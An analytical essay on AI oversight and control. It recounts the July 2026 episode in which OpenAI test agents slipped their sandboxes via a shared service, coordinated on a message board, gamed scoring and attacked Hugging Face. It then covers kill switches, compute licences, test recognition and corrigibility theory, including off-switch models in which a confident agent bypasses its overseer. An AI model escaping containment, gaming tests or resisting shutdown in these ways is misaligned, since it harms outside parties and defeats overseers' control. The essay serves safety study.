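*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal systems often have fewer safeguards and more powers than public ones. Some comply with any request, because researchers find that useful. Some can change the company's code or start training runs. Internal systems may also change continuously, whereas a public product usually has distinct versions that customers rely on.

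Kwon and Casper examined three laws and a bill as they stood in January 2026, and found gaps in all of them:

- The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research. Providers largely decide for themselves which changes to a model require a new assessment.
- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Both rely on quarterly summaries from the company, and neither provides for independent verification.
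- A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators enforce its rules only when a company releases a system externally.

If a developer modifies an internal system every day, a quarterly summary covers about 90 versions of it. Deadlines for reporting incidents, which are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, don't help until the company notices an incident. Public products generate complaints, news stories and independent research, which can alert a regulator even if the company says nothing. Internal systems generate none of these, so the regulator relies on the company even to know what to ask for.

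These gaps will matter more if companies don't release their best models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some unreleased models were more capable than any public one and harder to control. One option under discussion was to restrict future models to the laboratories. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risks.

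### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed that an internal model can cause harm outside the company that developed it. OpenAI was testing how well several models, running as agents, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, isolated computers where software can run without affecting anything else. But many of them communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The model responsible for most of the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

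METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the scoring software worked.

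The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test in which agents are using a message board. They advise that it doesn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline. Testing resumes on 7 July |
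| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and blocks the test from running at all |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
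| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the prototype's family of models has shut down, and OpenAI locks the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

It took OpenAI nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents as the attackers, and four of those days came after Hugging Face's announcement. The attack had subsided by then. METR reports that many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July but doesn't know why. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

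The company could stop any of these systems once it knew about them, but it didn't find the last one until 29 July. A developer can fully recall an internal model only if it has a complete list of where the model is running.

The isolation failed because it didn't cover a service that all the agents shared. The sandboxes limited direct access to the internet, but agents could install software through this service, which could reach the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service. Mediation was therefore incomplete, because there was a path around the check. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses for its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also wasn't monitoring the agents' written reasoning in these tests.

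OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the company improved the monitoring after learning what these agents had done. An earlier alert also might not have led to an earlier stop, because at the time of the June alert, two weeks before the attack, staff saw the message board and let the test continue.

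METR's report is the best independent evidence, but it has limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope and could redact confidential details. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and response, so the dates on which OpenAI detected and stopped the agents come from its own account.

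### Two pauses in training

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that the pause lasted two weeks. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also introduced a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

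On 20 September, another research model got past the internet restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring software detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff were then unsure whether it was supposed to stop, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The 30-minute rule may not have covered this alert, but the episode shows that when an automatic stop fails, the people meant to back it up can be confused too.

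OpenAI then paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Reports differ on the reason. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, writes that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says OpenAI's own report links the pause to the escape on 20 September. The second account fits the dates better, because the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September.

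OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research hadn't verified this.

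### How much happens before a stop

An agent can do a great deal between the moment something goes wrong and the moment it stops. If it acts every s seconds, the stop takes T seconds and there are c copies, the number of actions is

N = c · T / s

If an agent acts once every two seconds and is shut down 15 minutes after a fault begins, it takes 450 actions in that time. A hundred copies would take 45,000. If each action were a 40-euro refund, the refunds would total 1.8 million euros.

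Noticing the fault and deciding what to do usually take up most of that time. The table shows one plausible breakdown of the 15 minutes.

| Stage | Time | Actions by one agent | Actions by 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 10 min | 300 | 30,000 |
| Deciding to stop | 4 min 25 s | About 132 | 13,250 |
| Carrying out the stop | 35 s | About 18 | 1,750 |
| Total | 15 min | 450 | 45,000 |

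In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that stops research models within 35 seconds once a person or a monitoring program has decided to intervene. Every research job has an identification number. When a job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if the job has been stopped. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to avoid checking every request afresh.

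This design doesn't rely on the job to shut itself down. But it stops only the model's output, and the job's own code keeps running, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains. A program that the model had already written and started could therefore carry on. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. That is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes time and money, but it would be a harder choice for a hospital that relies on a model during surgery. OpenAI says its public service has a more centralised design and that it can already take models there offline, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports.

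CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction arrives, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. At one action every two seconds, the system in the September case could have taken 4,500 actions in two and a half hours. Eliminating the 35-second last stage would have prevented about 18 of them.

The rate of one action every two seconds is only an example, and difficult work may go more slowly. DeBardeleben writes that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July attack. Over three days, that averages about one every 15 seconds for all the agents together, though Hugging Face could count only the actions in its own records.

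A deployer can also reduce the damage by limiting how fast the system's actions take effect, rather than by stopping the system sooner. If the shop's payment gate allowed ten refunds a minute across all copies, the shop would lose at most 6,000 euros in 15 minutes, from 150 refunds. The limit would still work if nobody noticed the fault until morning, but the loss would be larger.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that overseers be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The safe state matters because a stop can interrupt a task partway through. If the refund agent halts after cancelling an order but before returning the money, the customer has neither the lamp nor the 40 euros.

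Article 14 sets no time limit, so a system that takes two and a half hours to stop might comply if its risks were low enough. The article was due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amending law has postponed it and the other rules on high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A refund agent or a research model in a security test would probably not count as high-risk.

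### Weights that anyone can copy

A provider that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of its control over the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them on a computer that has no connection to the provider. If the provider deletes the file from its website, existing copies still work, and their owners can upload them elsewhere. The provider can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. It also can't recall the weights the way a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes, because there are no registration records of who has copies, and people who like a model's fault have no reason to give their copies up.

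Open weights also make some systems easier to govern. A shop that runs its refund agent on a downloaded model can keep the same version for ten years, regardless of the supplier's updates. It can also inspect every weight and stop the agent by switching off a server. However, the provider and the regulator lose control over the copies that everybody else runs.

Since nobody can withdraw the file, any safeguard has to be in the weights and survive attempts to remove it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests isn't enough, because light retraining can undo it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over 10,000 steps, didn't fully restore the missing knowledge, whereas earlier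 safeguards had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers detected no loss in unrelated abilities from the filtering.

Filtering makes misuse harder but not impossible. An attacker with enough suitable text and computing power can continue training for longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that appeared in their input.

In later experiments by Roland and colleagues, filtering left most of the unwanted abilities in place when half of the sensitive texts were unlabelled. A provider could instead publish a model like theirs without its removable modules, but if it later found that too much knowledge had remained in the core, it couldn't correct the copies people had already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open weights than for a model the provider can still withdraw.

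### An agent that pays its own way

When an AI agent's creator has given up control of it, who can stop it depends mainly on where its model runs. Suppose someone gives an agent a digital wallet, instructs it to write product descriptions for money, rent servers with its earnings and keep a copy of itself on each, and then deletes the passwords. If the agent rents its model from a provider, the provider can close its account, which leaves the agent unable to act even though it still has money. If the agent runs an open-weight model on the servers it rents, there is no single point where someone can cut off the model.

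Each hosting company could still switch off the servers it rents out, if it knew what was running there. A bank could freeze an account, and some digital currencies have issuers that can freeze coins, but others don't. A court could order any of these companies to act, but it would first have to find them, and they might be in ten countries. Nobody could update the agent without its passwords.

Stopping most of the copies may not be enough, because a single remaining copy could rent new servers and start again. If 20 hosting companies each have one copy on their servers, and each independently has a 90% chance of finding and removing it, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

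The full version of this case is still largely hypothetical, but parts of it occurred in the July incident. OpenAI's agents stored files in an account at another company and relayed their traffic through a program belonging to a customer of a third company. OpenAI could still stop the agents because the models ran on its own computers, but stopping them didn't remove what they had left behind. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service.

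### Computing hardware as a control point

Every AI system needs hardware to run on, even a copy that nobody can recall. The unreviewed paper *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) argues that computing power is a good point of control because people can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular users. A large data centre is hard to hide, and its owner can cut off a customer.

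Chips could also enforce limits themselves. In one approach, which researchers have so far developed only as prototypes, a chip runs only with a digitally signed licence that specifies how much computation it may do and until when. The chip can check the licence without a network connection, but then nobody can cancel the licence remotely. If licences last 24 hours and an authority refuses to renew one, the agent may run for almost another day. At one action every two seconds, it could take up to 43,200 actions in that time, unless it reaches the computation limit first.

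Controlling hardware is a much weaker way to control small models than large ones. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs about 3.5 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes, or at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. An authority might track clusters of such chips but can't track every laptop, and chips that people already own have no licence mechanism. An agent may also use someone else's computers without permission.

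A limit on computation also restricts how much an agent does, but not which actions it takes. A refund agent needs the same computing power to pay a fraudster as to pay an honest customer. Limits are therefore most useful where harm grows with computation, as when an agent sends millions of unwanted messages, and least useful where a single action can cause a disaster.

Chandra and colleagues use licences to let the people affected by an agent decide together whether it may run. Supporters and opponents each contribute from a fixed allowance, and the system measures the support on each side as

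S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. The formula gives more weight to the number of people than to the size of their contributions. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each, which gives (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent contributes 36 units, which gives 36. The agent may run, although its opponent contributed more than all its supporters together. Greater support buys it more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise. If support later falls too low, the agent gets no new licence.

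The paper considers such a market inappropriate for catastrophic or irreversible harm, so it excludes those cases. It also assumes that each participant is a real and distinct person. Its main unsolved problem is that the agent might influence the people who decide whether it may continue. For example, a refund agent whose licence depended on customers' support could win that support by approving their claims.

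## Does governing a system depend on its cooperation?

An agent that approves claims to keep its licence is responding to the rules that govern it, which most machines don't do. The pressure in a boiler is the same whether or not an inspector is reading the gauge, so she can trust the reading. If an AI system behaves differently when someone checks it, or acts to avoid being switched off, its overseers may be unable to govern it even with good instruments and a working switch.

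### Response to oversight

Rost proposes that this kind of response, not raw capability, determines whether disclosure can restore oversight. He says a powerful climate model and a protein-folding program should remain governable. No person could do their calculations, but neither changes its results because someone has published its code or checked its predictions. A much weaker system could be harder to govern if it adapted to each check. For example, if the refund agent could read the shop's audit plan, which covers refunds above 30 euros, it could start paying doubtful claims in amounts of 29 euros. That would take little intelligence but make the audit nearly useless.

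Rost offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. Evidence against it would be a strategically adaptive system that outsiders could control once they had full information, or a passive system that remained ungovernable after full disclosure. His own study may contain an example of the second. He says that no disclosure can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but this would be true even of a model that never reacted to a test. Adaptive response may be one reason disclosure fails, but it can't be the only one.

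The adaptive-response hypothesis also conflicts with his broader claim that opacity changes in kind as systems become more capable. He says either of two findings would refute that claim, and the hypothesis predicts both: a highly capable system whose opacity is mere secrecy, and a weak system that games its evaluation.

### What a recognised test is worth

Some models can already recognise when they are being tested. Rost cites research that puts their accuracy at close to 80%. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this recognition can affect how a model behaves.

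A successful test is weaker evidence if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. When the shop ran 1,000 test claims without a wrongful refund, it could rule out error rates above about 0.3%. Now suppose the agent recognised 800 of those claims as tests and handled them with special care. Only the other 200 show how it normally works. Since 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05, the shop can rule out only rates above about 1.5%. A 1.5% rate would mean 150 wrongful refunds on a night with 10,000 claims. If the agent recognised every test, the shop would learn nothing from a clean result about how it behaves on an ordinary night.

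A failure during a test is still informative, because an agent that misbehaves when it has recognised a test will probably misbehave at other times too. The shop can also have a clerk check a random sample of the real refunds the agent has paid. This leaves the agent no artificial claims to recognise, but it finds errors only after they have happened.

### Can people judge a system more capable than they are?

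Even a system that behaves the same in every test may be hard to oversee if nobody can tell good performance from bad. In an unreviewed paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume the governors and the governed have roughly similar minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. To see what depends on this assumption, he imagines a superintelligent system that holds limited powers of government while human institutions oversee it.

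Central banks show how oversight normally copes with a smaller gap in knowledge. Legislators may know much less than the bankers about monetary policy, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If the bank explains itself badly, the other two checks still work. Rost argues that all three would fail together if legislators couldn't judge the bank's performance at all. If three independent checks each miss 20% of serious errors, all three miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. But if they all depend on one overseer's judgement, and that judgement fails 20% of the time, adding checks doesn't lower the failure rate.

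Rost's argument requires reasoning that people couldn't follow even with full access to it. Opacity alone isn't enough, because better tools might let people follow a model's reasoning as a patient reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion. Rost accepts that if such tools succeeded, one of the failures he identifies would turn out to be a technical problem. Evidence that separate checks continued to work independently across a very wide gap in ability would also count against his argument.

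People don't always need abilities comparable to a system's to judge its results. A short program can check a formal proof that no human could have found. Rost's argument is much stronger for questions such as whether an economic policy served the public, because the overseer needs to know what would have happened without the policy. A superintelligent adviser might be the only one able to estimate that.

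Rost considers the objection that his conclusion is circular, since he defines a system as beyond human understanding and then finds that humans can't oversee it. He replies that his criteria give varied results when he applies them to existing institutions, so not everything fails them. That is a fair defence of the criteria, but his conclusion about a system beyond human understanding still follows largely from how he defined it.

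### An agent that accepts correction

If overseers can't always judge a system, corrigibility would help. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say a corrigible agent must accept correction and shutdown, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

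Some researchers argue that most agents built to maximise a score would resist correction by default. If an agent earns points by completing tasks, it will usually earn fewer if it is shut down, so actions that prevent a shutdown get a higher expected score. In this literature, an "incentive" to resist means only that such actions have a higher expected score, and doesn't require the agent to fear death.

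Programmers could try giving the agent points for shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points if it keeps working, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. It can give up 1 point to persuade people, which either lowers that chance to 10% or raises it to 90%.

| Points for shutting down | Expected score if it does nothing | If it discourages a press | If it encourages a press |
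|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

An agent that gets too few points for shutting down does best by resisting, while one that gets too many does best by getting itself switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent leaves the shutdown button alone only if shutting down earns about as many points as it expects from carrying on, and that expectation changes all the time.

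A technique called utility indifference continually adjusts an agent's score for shutting down to equal the score it expects from continuing to run. Soares and colleagues examine one version and find two faults, one of which is that the agent gains nothing from a successful shutdown. An agent writing software for construction machinery would therefore make no effort to ensure that the machines also stopped when someone pressed the shutdown button.

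The other fault is that the agent can gain by causing the button to be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, an average of 5. If the button is pressed, the agent instead gets the score it would expect given no press. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The agent then expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands, so it will build the arm.

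*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that no single reward function can meet all of the 2015 paper's criteria in every environment of a class where the agent can, among other things, be switched off or tamper with its own reward. It proposes several separate scores in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety scores. No amount of task reward could then outweigh a shutdown order. Someone would still have to define the safety scores correctly, and training would have to produce a system that followed them.

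### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and only the human knows which. The robot's choices have these expected values:

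- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot does best by deferring to the human, because the human will stop it only when the action would do harm. Disabling the off switch would reduce the expected value from 7 to 1.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

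7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e.

Deferring is worth more than 1 as long as the overseer's error rate, e, is below 6/13, or about 46%. If the overseer is wrong one time in ten, deferring is still worth 5.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more elaborate model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be wrong to defer to the child and shouldn't offer an off switch.

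An agent that is less sure of people's wishes than its evidence warrants will defer more but do less useful work. In simulations, this loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. A provider under commercial pressure would therefore have a reason to make its agent more confident.

### When the reason to defer disappears

The agent's reason to defer also weakens as it learns. In the table, the payoffs stay the same while the probability that the action is good increases.

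| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Almost every human overseer errs at least once in 500 decisions, so a sufficiently confident agent would act without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, when the human's rationality is limited. Avoiding oversight does little harm if the agent's confidence is justified, because it would rarely need correcting, but it is dangerous if the agent is confident and wrong.

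Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines that danger, using agents whose programmers have misdescribed what people might value. Suppose the refund agent's programmers left the shop's reputation out of every goal it considers possible. When the manager tries to stop it from refusing loyal customers, the agent can't infer that reputation matters, so it can only conclude that she has made a mistake. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection with an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction. Even if that agent were uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and studied the question carefully, it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

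An agent can also misjudge how often its overseer errs. If it estimates that the manager errs half the time when she really errs 5% of the time, it will act on its own, for an expected value of 1, when deferring would yield 6.35. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision. A robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

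Deferring also doesn't always make sense when each side has information that the other lacks. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the agent knows only whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The payoffs are illustrative, and all four combinations of version and code type are equally likely.

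| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy code | +3 | −1 |
| Modern code | −5 | +3 |

If the agent always asks before running code but can't show the code to the overseer, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the average result is 0.5. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.25. But if she can see the code, always asking is best, with an average of 1.5. Better information can therefore help the overseer decide and also give the agent more reason to defer to her.

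These models describe agents that calculate expected values from explicit beliefs. Language models aren't programmed with explicit probabilities, so the results are a better guide to what to look for than to what today's systems will do. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which conjectures that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal, discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's more hopeful view that training which rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown may produce reliably corrigible agents. The paper concedes that its conjecture holds only where this training fails to carry over to new situations. Researchers can test whether it carries over, but a model that recognises the test could make the training look more successful than it was.

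### Rules carried inside the system

Some writers would rely on the system's own conduct for much more than shutdown. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want AI agents designed to obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Such agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons, as Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in a critical assessment, *The Law-Following AI Framework*. They would not necessarily have to obey every law, since an earlier series of posts, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, defines the idea as compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules".

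Rules inside the agent can address misconduct by the shop, which the shop's own controls can't. If the manager tells the agent to refuse refunds that consumer law requires, the payment gate has nothing to block, and the manager controls the gate anyway. A law-following agent would decline the instruction, which would make it less governable by the shop but potentially more governable by the consumer regulator.

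Speed is the other common argument. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel describes a platform that sent two million messages a second in 47 markets, while legal reviews of each new algorithm took weeks. He wants systems that enforce policy themselves, with kill switches and human review for difficult cases. In the opinion piece *Governing AI that actually listens*, the company founder Mavračić argues that central oversight will collapse when thousands of agents work across many organisations. He wants each agent to carry its own rules. For example, an insulin device could block a risky dose at two in the morning and alert a clinician.

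Both proposals combine two kinds of control. Ordinary code that blocks large doses in the insulin device is a gate, even though it sits inside the casing. The hospital can read, test and change it. Mavračić also wants systems that "genuinely understand and uphold" their limits, which would be a disposition of the model. The hospital couldn't inspect that in the same way.

A reader of Chandel's article objected that governance must be separate from whatever it governs, and compared his proposal to letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Sawaf makes a similar complaint about AI companies. Chandel answered that he wanted people to write the rules that bind the software, which makes his proposal similar to an ordinary gate.

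The objection is stronger when control depends on an agent's disposition to obey the law. An agent that always obeys the law and one that obeys it only when it detects an audit could give identical test results. If a regulator can't tell them apart, it is trusting the agent, or the company that trained it, and has no control of its own. The regulator also needs the provider to retrain the model when the law changes. Supporters of law-following AI accept part of this objection. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that governments must verify that agents will obey the law, even under orders to break it, before giving them public power.

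Dispositions still matter even though nobody can verify them completely. Most people obey most laws when no police officer is present, and no police force could cope if they didn't. An agent that rarely attempts anything forbidden gives its overseers fewer cases to examine, and they can confirm at least some of its good conduct by checking samples of its work.

### Cooperation and constraint together

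Cooperation and constraint can each make up for some of the other's failures. The refund agent might report that its voucher tool has no spending limit, as Soares and colleagues would want. A cooperative agent can also follow rules that no gate can check, such as treating poor spellers fairly. A gate still works if the agent's goals are wrong, if a customer deceives it, or if the provider replaces it with a less cooperative version.

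Suppose the agent proposes a wrongful payment once in every 1,000 claims, and the gate misses one wrongful payment in 100. If these failures are independent, one claim in 100,000 leads to a wrongful payment. At 10,000 claims a night, that is about one every ten nights, compared with ten a night without the gate. But if the agent looks for gaps such as the unchecked vouchers, the failures aren't independent, and the gate gives less protection even though this kind of agent needs it most.

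Soares and colleagues argue against building a system that would resist its creators if it could, because a very capable agent may get around limits that people considered solid. They compare constraining such a system to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They say designers should remove the incentive to resist instead. This is a good argument against relying on constraints alone, but a weaker one against using constraints as well, because nobody can yet confirm that a design has removed the incentive.

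A cooperative agent must also obey the right person. If a shop's agent accepts correction from anyone who claims to be the manager, a fraudster can pose as the manager and tell it to pay him. The shop needs a way to verify who gave an order, such as signed commands that ordinary code checks. Without such a check, an agent's willingness to accept correction could make it easier for the wrong person to govern.

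In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. According to Rost, the office worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, his community expected him to step down, and refusing would have hurt him politically. An AI agent has no comparable standing in a community to lose. Its overseers would have to impose consequences themselves, by retraining it, narrowing its permissions or switching it off, and they can do that reliably only with controls that work without its consent.
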